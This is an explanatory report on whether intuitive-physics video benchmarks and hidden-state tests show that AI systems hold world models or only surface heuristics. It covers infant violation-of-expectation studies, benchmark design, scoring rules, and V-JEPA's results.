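# Do intuitive-physics and hidden-state benchmarks detect world models or surface heuristics?

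## What would count as a world model, and what as a surface heuristic?

Intuitive physics is the everyday knowledge that objects still exist when they are out of sight, don't pass through one another, and fall when nothing holds them up. Researchers test AI systems for this knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. An intuitive-physics benchmark typically consists of short videos, some of which show impossible events. A hidden-state benchmark consists of questions about facts the system cannot observe at the time, such as what a closed box contains after someone moves objects around. Researchers have given such tests to video models, to language models, and to agents, which are systems that act in an environment such as a game or a kitchen.

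Many people take a good benchmark score as a sign that the system contains a world model, an internal representation of a situation's current state and how it changes, which the system uses to predict or to choose. Quanta Magazine compared this to a "computational snow globe" in 2025. The competing explanation is that the system relies on surface heuristics, rules that use observable regularities to give right answers on familiar cases without representing the state that explains those regularities. The disagreement is old. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network learns a world model by learning to predict the next word. Other prominent researchers attribute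 the same performance to approximate retrieval from memory.

### A ball behind a screen

At time t, the world is in some state s_t. The system receives only an observation o_t, which shows part of that state. The state then changes according to an update rule, s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t), where a_t is the action someone takes at time t (there may be none if the system is only watching a video). A hidden state is a fact in s_t that o_t leaves out at the moment it matters. Machine-learning papers also use "hidden state" for the numbers a network computes from its input, which this report calls the internal representation.

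A system can infer a hidden state only from what it observed earlier. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) describes a world model as compressing the history of observations and actions, h_t, into an internal state, z_t, and predicting how z_t changes in response to actions.

Suppose a ball rolls from left to right along a table at 10 centimetres per second. A screen hides the stretch from 40 to 60 centimetres, so the ball is out of sight for two seconds. During that time, its position is part of s_t but not of o_t.

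Two systems, a tracker and an edge-matcher, watch the video. The tracker stores the ball's position and speed, and adds 10 centimetres to the position every second. It also stores where the solid objects are, and stops the ball when it reaches one. The edge-matcher stores no position. It has learned from many earlier videos that an object that vanishes at one edge of a screen reappears at the other edge after a short wait. When the space behind the screen is empty, both systems make the same correct prediction, so more videos of this kind would not distinguish them.

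Now someone places a wall at the 50 mark, in full view of both systems, before the screen goes up. The ball hits the wall and stays hidden, which only the tracker predicts.

| Situation | What happens | Tracker | Edge-matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty space behind the screen | Ball comes out at the right edge after 2 seconds | Correct | Correct |
| Wall at the 50 mark | Ball stays hidden, resting against the wall | Correct | Predicts that the ball comes out |
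| Empty space; someone lifts the screen after 1 second | Ball is at the 50 mark | Correct | Has no answer |

The wall has to be visible beforehand. Otherwise the tracker would also fail, even with correct physics, because h_t would contain no information about the wall.

Even a fair wall test, as a single item, provides little evidence for or against a world model. An edge-matcher that had seen enough walls could pass by learning an extra rule ("if a wall went in, nothing comes out"), though it would fail if the wall had a ball-sized hole in it. A tracker that kept an excellent record of the ball but no record of walls would fail the original test.

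A separate problem is that the test material can contain shortcut cues, which are features that correlate with the right answer but are not what the test is meant to measure. If the wall videos were filmed late in the day, in yellower light than the others, a system could answer correctly from the light alone. Mitchell describes a real case. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to rate a lesion as malignant when the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training data. The ruler was the shortcut cue, and the network's surface heuristic was to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy. Violation-of-expectation tests are meant to remove such cues by comparing reactions to possible and impossible versions of the same event.

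### Three grades of evidence

Correct answers alone are the weakest evidence for a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, yet it would seem odd to say that the program had a model of the game. Such a table is feasible only because tic-tac-toe has so few possible games. Nobody could store an answer for every possible video, so a high score on a large and varied test is evidence against plain memorisation. It is much weaker evidence against the edge-matcher, because that heuristic's single short rule covers an unlimited number of scenes.

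Correct answers are better evidence of a world model if the system still answers correctly after the tester changes the scene. The tester can change the colour, the camera angle or the width of a screen while keeping the physics the same. Or the tester can make a small change that reverses the right answer but leaves the scene looking almost the same, as the wall does. Older systems often failed such tests. Mitchell cites a network that seemed skilled at the Atari game Breakout, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels. In another case, from 2019, a language model seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another, but it was relying on cues such as how many words the two shared.

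Success after such changes is stronger evidence of a world model, though how much stronger depends on which changes the tester thought of. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell warns that a network with very many parameters can hold an enormous collection of narrow rules, which together produce behaviour that looks like a world model and breaks down only when a situation is new enough.

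For the strongest of the three grades, the researcher must find an internal variable that carries the state, alter it, and check that the answers change to match. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) illustrates this with a well-known story, which Beckmann and Queloz retell in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Two friends play the board game Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside hears them but cannot see the board, and after many games it begins to call out legal moves. The friends find two sorts of seed on the crow's perch, laid out in the position of the current game. They rearrange the seeds, and it calls out a move that is legal only in the new position, so mimicry of sounds is no longer a plausible explanation.

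To find stored information in a neural network, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read it from the frozen model's internal representations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a list of numbers z from inside the network, computes w · z + b with learned weights w and a learned offset b, and answers yes if the result is positive. One such probe might answer whether the ball is past the 50 mark. Since a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, changing the stored information is as important as reading it. In the tracker, suppose the wall stands at 50 and the stored position is 45. If researchers change the 45 to 55, on the far side of the wall, and the tracker's predictions depend on this number, its answer should switch from "stays hidden" to "comes out in half a second". This test can't be run on the edge-matcher because it has no such number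 to change.

Li and colleagues turn this into a definition. They split the network into two halves. The first half, f₁, computes the internal representation z from the input, and the second half, f₂, computes the output from z. The representation contains a world model if a simple function g recovers from z some simplified description φ(s) of the world, such as the position of the ball:

g(f₁(o)) = φ(s)

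Here o stands for whatever the network has observed, including earlier frames. Both g and φ must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, because if they could be any functions, the equation would hold for any network. Li and colleagues also add conditions to exclude trivial cases.

A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers the same description directly from the input. Suppose the input is a list of a ball's positions, and the last two before it goes behind a screen are 30 and 40 centimetres, one second apart. The hidden position n seconds later is then 40 + n × (40 − 30). For any given n this is a linear function of the input, so a linear probe that recovers the position from inside the network shows nothing about what the network has computed. If a wall at 50 centimetres stops the ball, the position is the smaller of 50 and the formula's result.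 No linear function of the input gives that result across balls of different speeds, so a linear probe that recovers it is evidence about what the network has computed.

A world model is *emergent* if the description cannot simply be read off the output either. If developers train a network to report where a ball is, its internal encoding of the ball's position is not emergent. A world model is *causal* if some describable aspect of the output depends on it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so it was a causal model of one fact about the writer and far from a complete account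 of the network.

The definition is deliberately modest. It allows for *local* world models, which work only in some situations, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have no other kind. It also covers only the state of the world at one moment, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. A full demonstration for the ball would have to show as well that the stored position changes from one second to the next according to T.

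### Does the score measure what it is said to measure?

Most published results are scores and belong to the two weaker grades. Whether they support claims about world models depends on their construct validity, a concept from psychological testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon in question. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excluded benchmarks that needed video, so its percentages do not apply directly to intuitive-physics tests.

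In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat validity as a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and more ambitious conclusions need more of them. A score on ball-and-screen videos can indicate performance on more videos from the same source, provided that the sample is large, random and independent of the model. Extending this conclusion to other physics tests requires evidence that the result is robust. A claim about intuitive physics in general requires an argument that the tests capture what the phrase means. The claim that a world model produced the score goes further, since it concerns how the system does the task and not only how well.

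Inferring from one test to another is less reliable than it seems. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, the best-known image-classification benchmark, using the original method, models scored about 11 to 14% lower on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that model rankings on tests of supposedly different abilities correlated as strongly as rankings on tests of the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as a scoring method, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a concept. Two physics benchmarks built to the same template may therefore agree because of the template.

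### The dispute over the term

Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey over 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and find that the term's meaning varies by field. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, it means a learned version of T that an agent uses to predict possible futures before acting. In computer vision, it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes. Reinforcement learning researchers judge a model by whether it improves decisions, while computer vision researchers judge it by how good its output looks, so progress under one meaning may not be progress under the other.

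At the permissive end of the definitions, Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that every language model is a world model. Its state is the text so far, its action is to add one token (a word or piece of a word), and its update rule appends that token to the text. Dubois grants that this update rule is trivial and calls language models a degenerate case. The construction is formally sound, but a program that merely counts which words follow which would also qualify as a world model, so the definition cannot help interpret a test score.

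Stricter definitions exclude many systems. Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, has in mind the kind of explicit record that a video game keeps of its characters, their locations and their belongings. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires the ability to model data from every perceptual modality, which rules out any system that handles only text or only silent video. Kim reserves the term for a system whose internal state summarises more than the current observation, evolves over time and reflects the consequences of actions. Models that learn by watching may not meet the last condition. Kim notes that, unless a model has further assumptions or data from interventions, it can learn to predict the events it sees without learning what would have happened under a different action.

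There is also a philosophical disagreement about what a world model should represent. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the realist view that a world model should mirror the structure of reality with the pragmatist view that it is a map for action. On the pragmatist view, for example, a hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is but does not need to simulate particles. Tests of intuitive physics fit this view better, because a system can track a ball behind a screen without representing mass or friction.

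In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) raise a more damaging objection, that the idea of a world model may be too flexible to test. They borrow a thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes that checks whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. A complete record of the dominoes gives the physical cause, that none of its neighbours fell, but not the reason, that 641 is prime. A defender of world models can reply that "641 is prime" might itself be one of the stored states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states may encode anything, no failure could count against the idea. They are arguing against the claim that having a world model amounts to human-like understanding, but their objection applies equally to anyone who sees a good score and then looks for some state that would explain it. It has much less force when researchers name the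 variable and the method of reading it before the experiment, because a claim such as "a linear probe can recover the ball's position, and changing that position changes the prediction" can turn out to be false.

A last group of researchers doubts that world models and surface heuristics are distinct. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that orders models by the questions they can answer. It starts with a look-up table of stored answers, followed by a map, which shows where things are but not how they move. Next is an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets that moves but cannot show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. A simulator can, because it includes the forces. The ball example has intermediate cases too, such as an edge-matcher with a timer that starts when the ball vanishes and runs faster for faster balls. As long as the space behind the screen is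 empty, the timer and the ball's position carry the same information, and resetting the timer changes the prediction just as moving the stored position would. Under Li and colleagues' definition, this could count as a local world model, one that fails if there is a wall behind the screen.

One network can also contain both kinds of mechanism. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with heuristics, and Mitchell suspects that people do much the same. Beckmann and Queloz therefore advise asking which mechanism a given model uses on a given task, rather than where language models as a class belong on such a scale. The mechanism may differ between the ball that rolls freely and the ball that hits a wall.

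## How are violation-of-expectation video tests built?

Most intuitive-physics benchmarks copy a method that psychologists devised for infants. Jean Piaget had found that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they think a hidden object no longer exists. But searching takes two coordinated actions, lifting the cloth and grasping the toy, and a young baby may be unable to combine them even if it knows the toy is there. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, designed a test that only requires an infant to look.

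A wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage lay flat at first, then swung up and over like a drawbridge, turning 180 degrees to lie flat on the far side, and swung back. Twenty-one infants, about five and a half months old, watched this repeatedly with nothing behind the screen. A trial normally ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. Trials continued until looking time over three trials in a row had dropped to half its initial level or less, which took about seven trials on average. Psychologists call this loss of interest habituation.

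The experimenters then put a yellow box in the screen's path and showed each infant two test events in alternation. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and returned to its starting position. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, as if the box were no longer there, then returned to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch unnoticed to an identical stage without the box. Observers who could not see the stage recorded how long each infant looked.

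The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. To find it odd, an infant would have to remember the box while the screen hid it and expect one solid object to stop another. The box is a hidden state, like the ball behind the screen in the earlier example. Habituation strengthened the evidence because the infants had seen the 180-degree swing many times but had never seen the 120-degree swing. An infant who ignored the box and preferred new sights should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. A second group of 22 infants, who saw the box off to one side where it could block neither swing, showed no overall preference.

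### Impossible or merely familiar?

Babies sometimes prefer familiar sights to new ones. In a 1982 experiment, infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30, as if they wanted to finish looking at the first object before moving on. An infant still taking in the 180-degree swing might look longer at it for that reason alone.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put this objection into a simple model. Looking time starts from a general level L. It rises by C if the swing differs from the one in habituation and falls by C if it is the same. It rises by P if the event is impossible and falls by P if it is possible. (A further term, for whether the box is new, is the same for both test events and cancels out.) After habituation to the 180-degree swing, the model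 gives:

- impossible event (180 degrees, box in the path): L − C + P
- possible event (120 degrees, box in the path): L + C − P

The difference is 2P − 2C. It can be positive because infants react to impossibility (P > 0) or because they prefer the familiar swing (C < 0), and the 1985 comparison cannot separate these explanations. If the infants instead habituate to the possible event, the impossible event has the new swing, and the difference becomes 2P + 2C. Adding the two differences gives 4P, which does not depend on familiarity.

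Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events and then tested each infant on four events. Looking times depended on how novel or familiar the events were, and apparently not on whether they were impossible. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the objection predicts.

Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend the method, which one of them helped to invent. They reply that if infants simply preferred the familiar swing, they would look longer at it wherever the box stood, yet the preference vanished when the box was out of the way. In the original data, however, infants in the control group who saw the 180-degree swing first did look longer at it, though only in the first pair of trials. A 1987 replication supports the method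 better. Infants who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who failed to habituate looked equally at both. The objection predicts the reverse, because the infants who failed to habituate had the most left to take in.

Other experiments avoid the problem by skipping habituation. In a 1993 experiment, infants aged four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in mid-air and the box stayed there than when the hand released it on a platform. They looked equally long at both positions when the hand kept hold of the box.

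In another experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, a toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half but never appeared in the window. Infants looked longer when the rabbit was tall enough that it should have been visible there than when it was short. Critics proposed that infants attend only to the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, which includes the window only when the rabbit is tall. But infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, looked equally long at both events. A second rabbit would explain why the window stayed empty. Both groups saw the same test events, so the appearance of those events alone cannot account for the difference between the groups.

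These replies defend the method better than they defend the drawbridge experiment. Pooled data also support the method. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants. They measured the violation effect as how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one, and the novelty effect as how much longer they looked at the expected event than on the last habituation trial. The effects were similar in size, at about 2.1 and 1.7 seconds, but different factors predicted them, which suggests that the violation effect is not just a form of the novelty effect. Habituation predicted a larger novelty effect but not a larger violation effect, and the infants' age predicted only the violation effect. One test suggested that journals had favoured positive results on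 violations, and another found no sign of it. The method remains disputed, and Paulus (2022) argues that psychologists should stop using it.

Even defenders of the violation-of-expectation method accept that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. Margoni and colleagues warn that a looking-time difference twice as large does not mean the violation was twice as surprising. This limit matters when testing machines because their surprise scores look precise.

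### From looking time to a surprise score

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) replaces looking time with a plausibility score, one number per video. A system may derive the score in any way, for example from a probability or a prediction error. The benchmark supplies 15,000 training videos of possible events in place of a habituation phase. The reasoning is that a model that has learned how objects behave should predict new possible videos fairly well and impossible ones badly.

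*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for models that predict video. The tester cuts the video into overlapping windows of 16 to 32 frames. In each window, the model receives the first part and predicts the rest, and the distance between the prediction and what follows is the surprise score for that window. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) averages these scores over each video and counts a pair as correct if the impossible video has the higher average. It finds that the surprise curves of the paired videos often have nearly the same shape, so noise can decide which average is higher.

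If a language model accepts video, the tester can instead ask it whether the events are plausible and require a yes or no. This method is easier to administer, but the answer depends on how well the model understands the question as well as on what it has extracted from the video.

### One set of four videos

Riochet and colleagues group their test videos into matched sets of four. In the simplest set on object permanence, the video opens with one or two objects in view. A screen rises until it hides them completely, then drops to reveal one or two objects. Pairing each opening with each ending gives the four videos.

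| | Ends with one object | Ends with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens with one object** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Opens with two objects** | Impossible | Possible |

Together, the two possible videos contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, combined differently. A system that scores each frame separately and adds up the results therefore gives both pairs the same total. If its surprise scores are a₁ and a₂ for the two openings and b₁ and b₂ for the two endings, the possible videos total (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) and the impossible ones total (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁), which are equal for any values.

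The same cancellation occurs when videos are compared in pairs. Suppose a system gives a high surprise score to any video that ends with two objects, perhaps because crowded pictures are harder to predict. It ranks the pair that opens with one object correctly, because the impossible video ends with two, but it gets the pair that opens with two objects wrong, because there the possible video ends with two. It therefore scores 50%. If the tester had made only the first pair, the system would have scored 100% without using the opening.

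The swap does not remove cues that come from comparing frames. A system could pass this set by checking whether the picture after the screen drops matches the picture before it rose. Riochet and colleagues guard against the simplest version of this rule with videos that contain two opposite violations. An object absent at the start appears in the middle and is gone by the end, so the first and last segments match. A rule that compares each visible segment with the one before it would still work. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* raises the related problem that a teleporting object also disturbs the ordinary statistics of motion in a video, which a system could detect without tracking objects.

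Besides permanence, the benchmark covers shape constancy (objects keep their shape) and continuity (objects do not jump from place to place). Each principle has 18 scenarios, which vary the number of objects, how they move and whether the violation happens behind a screen or in plain view. The test set has 200 renderings of each scenario, with random shapes, textures, paths and camera positions. Violations in plain view involve no hidden state, so the score on hidden violations is a better measure of state tracking than the total score.

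### ADEPT, Physical Concepts, InfLevel and GRASP

Between 2019 and 2023, other groups kept the comparison of possible and impossible events but chose different controls.

Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, made videos in which, for example, a yellow cube seems to vanish behind an occluder (anything that blocks the view). They also built a model, ADEPT, to evaluate the videos. One part of ADEPT turns each frame into a rough list of objects, simplifying everything except the occluders to an ellipsoid. The other part keeps a set of guesses about where the objects are, moves them forward with a physics engine and updates them against the next frame. Because ADEPT was built to track objects, we don't need a benchmark to tell us whether it has a world model. It often did as well as people,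 which shows that coarse tracking is enough to do well on such videos, but not that it is necessary.

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) released a set of synthetic videos called Physical Concepts. DeepMind, where most of the team worked, lists five concepts: solidity, object persistence, continuity, "unchangeableness" (objects keep their features) and directional inertia (moving objects do not change direction without cause). The team's model, PLATO, learned its physics from video, but its success depended critically on representing the scene as separate objects. This suggests a condition for learning the concepts that comparing possible and impossible videos could not reveal by itself.

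The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) created InfLevel with developmental psychologists. It covers continuity, solidity and gravity, with some videos filmed in an infant laboratory and others simulated. *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, by Weihs and Kembhavi, describes one gravity test in which a person drops an object into a cup. The object should fall through if the cup has no bottom and stay if it has one. Crossing the two cups with the two outcomes gives two possible and two impossible cases, much as in IntPhys. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a video is possible, because the same fall is possible with one cup and impossible with the other.

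InfLevel also forbids any training on its videos. AI2's *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* explains that even fitting a linear probe could confuse what a model already represents with what it can learn from the test material. It also warns, as few benchmarks do, that events this tightly controlled make it easy to design a heuristic that scores well. AI2 therefore treats a low score as evidence of a basic failure, but interprets a high score in light of the model's training and built-in assumptions.

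*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar et al., 2023) tests language models that accept video. Its 16 physics tests cover eight concepts, including gravity, inertia, support and collision, and each test has 128 possible and 128 impossible videos. The model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ball's path is plausible, and is instructed to ignore the quality of the simulation. In some tests, occluders hide the impossible event so that no single frame reveals the answer. Colours, textures, camera angles and speeds vary at random, which weakens visual cues across many videos but doesn't cancel them exactly within a set.

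A separate first level of GRASP checks whether the model can recognise shapes, colours, positions and directions of movement. This makes failures easier to interpret, because a model that cannot report which way a ball is rolling will fail the physics questions for reasons unrelated to physics. The labels for individual concepts are less precise. When a ball ends up on the far side of a barrier behind an occluder, it may have passed through (violating solidity) or jumped across (violating continuity), and the video does not show which. People answered about 80% of the physics questions correctly.

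### IntPhys 2

By 2025, some video models scored so high on the first IntPhys that it could no longer distinguish well between them. Bordes and colleagues at Meta replaced it with a harder test of 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long, in photorealistic scenes with moving shadows and changing light. It covers four principles: permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity.

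Each scene again has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick stands in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, and if the path is clear, it should roll on. The four videos pair each path with each outcome, so each outcome is possible on one path and impossible on the other. The edge-matcher from the earlier example has a single rule, so it would get only one of the two cases right.

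Every test involves occlusion. Sometimes an object blocks the view, and sometimes the camera itself turns away and back, as when a person glances aside. The hidden periods extend to longer durations than in IntPhys, InfLevel or GRASP, so the model has to retain information for longer. The videos fall into three splits:

| Split | Scenes | Videos | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 5 | 60 | Checks sensitivity to tiny differences between renderings |
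| Main | 253 | 1,012 | Compares models at three levels of difficulty, with fixed and moving cameras |
| Held-out | 86 | 344 | Final test with moving cameras, realistic objects and distractors; the answers are not public |

Bordes and colleagues say that the four-video structure reduces low-level visual biases and prevents models from relying on shortcuts or dataset artefacts. They add that varied scenes reduce the risk of overfitting to one type of scene, and that withholding the answers to the last split protects it from contamination, in which test answers leak into training data. In their view, a model that solved that split would truly understand intuitive physics in complex settings.

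The structure supports the narrower claims better than the last one. A secret answer key rules out memorised answers, but not a general rule that happens to work across the scenes. Visual cues also probably cancel less exactly than in the first IntPhys. Clouds, wind and video compression alter the pixels slightly from one rendering to the next, which is why the debug split contains three versions of every video. These differences don't necessarily favour the right answer, but they add noise to comparisons of surprise scores.

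Low scores are also ambiguous. A model that takes 16 frames at a time can cover a ten-second video only at 1.6 frames per second, which may miss a fast movement. At a higher rate, the frames span less of the video, so the object may have disappeared before the first one. Bordes and colleagues name memory as a notable possible cause of low scores on their test. Margoni and colleagues describe a similar problem in an infant test, where girls of four and a half months detected an object rolling through an obstacle but boys of the same age did not. They attribute the boys' failure to depth perception, which matures later in boys. With a different layout, both sexes succeeded at two and a half months.

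For a human baseline, three people rated each video after watching ten examples of normal events. Their majority vote was correct about 96% of the time on the main split. This somewhat overstates individual accuracy. If three independent raters are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote will be right 97% of the time.

### Scoring rules and chance levels

The same surprise scores can produce very different results depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a model gives these scores to the four videos about one or two objects:

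- one object stays one (possible): 3
- one object becomes two (impossible): 5
- two objects stay two (possible): 6
- two objects become one (impossible): 8

The model has more difficulty with two objects at the start, which adds 3 to both the possible and the impossible video.

| Rule | What counts as correct | Result here | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Within a pair with the same opening, the impossible video scores higher | 2 of 2 | 1/2 |
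| Single-video accuracy | Each video falls on the right side of one fixed cutoff | 3 of 4 at best | 1/2 |
| Strict rule | Both impossible videos score higher than both possible ones | Fails | 1/6 |

Pairwise accuracy is the most lenient measure in this case, because the extra difficulty of two objects affects both videos in a pair. A model that assigns scores at random ranks half the pairs correctly on average, so chance accuracy is 1/2.

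Single-video accuracy is closer to what people do when they judge one clip at a time. A guesser that answers "possible" with probability q is right, on average, on a share q of the possible videos and 1 − q of the impossible ones. Because half the videos are possible, its average accuracy is 1/2 for any q, and a model that always answers "possible" scores exactly 50%. When the answers come from surprise scores, the tester must also fix the cutoff in advance, since choosing the best cutoff afterwards would lift even a guesser above 50%.

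The strict rule requires both impossible videos in a set to score higher than both possible ones. Four different scores can fall in 24 orders, and 4 of those satisfy the rule (2 orders for the impossible videos times 2 for the possible ones), so random scores would pass 1/6 of the time. In the example, the model fails because the possible video with two objects scores 6, while the impossible video that starts with one object scores 5. A model could have perfect pairwise accuracy and still fail the strict rule on every set.

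The first IntPhys uses two measures, relative error and absolute error, and random scores give an error of 1/2 on both. Relative error compares the total plausibility of the possible videos in a set with the total for the impossible ones. As printed, the formula counts a tie as correct, so a system that gave every video the same score would have no errors unless the tester broke ties at random. Absolute error compares videos across the whole test and equals 1 minus the probability that a randomly chosen possible video gets a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen impossible one.

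On the debug split of IntPhys 2, a language model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all three renderings of a video. A model that guesses independently each time has a 1/8 chance of getting credit, while one that always gives the same answer has a 1/2 chance.

These chance levels are averages, so a guesser can beat them by luck, especially with several attempts. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result on the main split. With 12 independent attempts at 1,012 yes-or-no questions, a guesser's best score would average about 52.6%. Runs of the same model resemble each other, so the true advantage is probably smaller. Each model had only one run on the held-out split, which avoids this problem. But that split's 344 videos make only 172 pairs, so a guesser's pairwise accuracy would fall between about 42.5% and 57.5%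 in 95% of runs.

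## Which models pass the video tests?

The best results on the older video tests come from V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reported that V-JEPA gave the impossible video the higher surprise score in 98% of IntPhys pairs, with no training on the task. A few months later, the same model scored close to chance on IntPhys 2.

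### How V-JEPA learns, and how the test works

V-JEPA learns by filling in gaps. It receives clips of 16 frames, about three seconds long, with large blocks masked out. One network, the encoder f, turns the visible part V_c into an internal representation. A second network, the predictor p, uses that to predict the representation of the masked part V_m. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, f̄, processes the whole clip and supplies the target. Training reduces the distance

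‖p(f(V_c)) − f̄(V_m)‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. Because the target is a representation and not a set of pixels, the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves in the wind. The videos carry no labels, and nothing in the design marks out objects in advance.

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA with the network frozen and masked future frames instead of random blocks. The model received the first C frames of each window. In each pair, they classified the video with the higher average surprise score over all windows as impossible.

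They compared V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, which fills similar gaps by predicting pixels, and with two multimodal language models of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models saw both videos of a pair and had to name the impossible one. The most informative comparison was with 20 untrained networks with random weights. If these networks score above 50%, something in the test material favours the right answer, and only a trained model's margin above the untrained score can come from learning.

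V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, and was the only model that clearly beat the untrained networks on all three. The comparison was slightly unfair to Gemini, which did not choose an answer in 10 to 15% of cases. Garrido and colleagues counted these cases as errors, although random guessing would have got about half of them right.

### Permanence, but not collisions

Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller version, V-JEPA Large, five times on tutorial videos alone to see how much training improves performance on each property. Its average on IntPhys is therefore lower than the 98% scored by the main model, V-JEPA Huge.

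| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA Large | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

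Training did not significantly improve V-JEPA's results on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The model does best when an object vanishes, jumps or changes shape, and worst when the outcome depends on how two objects interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate is too low to capture precise contact, that collisions are rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn about them.

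The InfLevel failures have a simpler cause, which is that V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. In the gravity test with the two cups, only an earlier clip shows whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA has no access to that clip. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's score rose, but so did the scores of the untrained networks, because an object that drops through and bounces on the table is harder to predict than one that stays put. The relabelled test therefore could no longer distinguish a model that understood physics from one that only found some videos harder to predict.

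### How much the settings matter

The GRASP and InfLevel scores are best cases because Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths and, for each property, kept the one that scored highest on the test itself. They describe the results as the best performance the model can attain. On IntPhys, they avoided choosing a context length by taking the lowest surprise across all of them at each starting frame.

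Choosing the best-scoring setting raises a model's score even if the model is only guessing. On 128 pairs, the size of one GRASP test, the best of five independent guessing runs would average about 55%. The untrained networks scored close to that on GRASP, although their scores may also reflect shortcut cues in the videos. Since they had the same choice of settings as the trained networks, the gap between trained and untrained scores measures learning better than the distance from 50% does.

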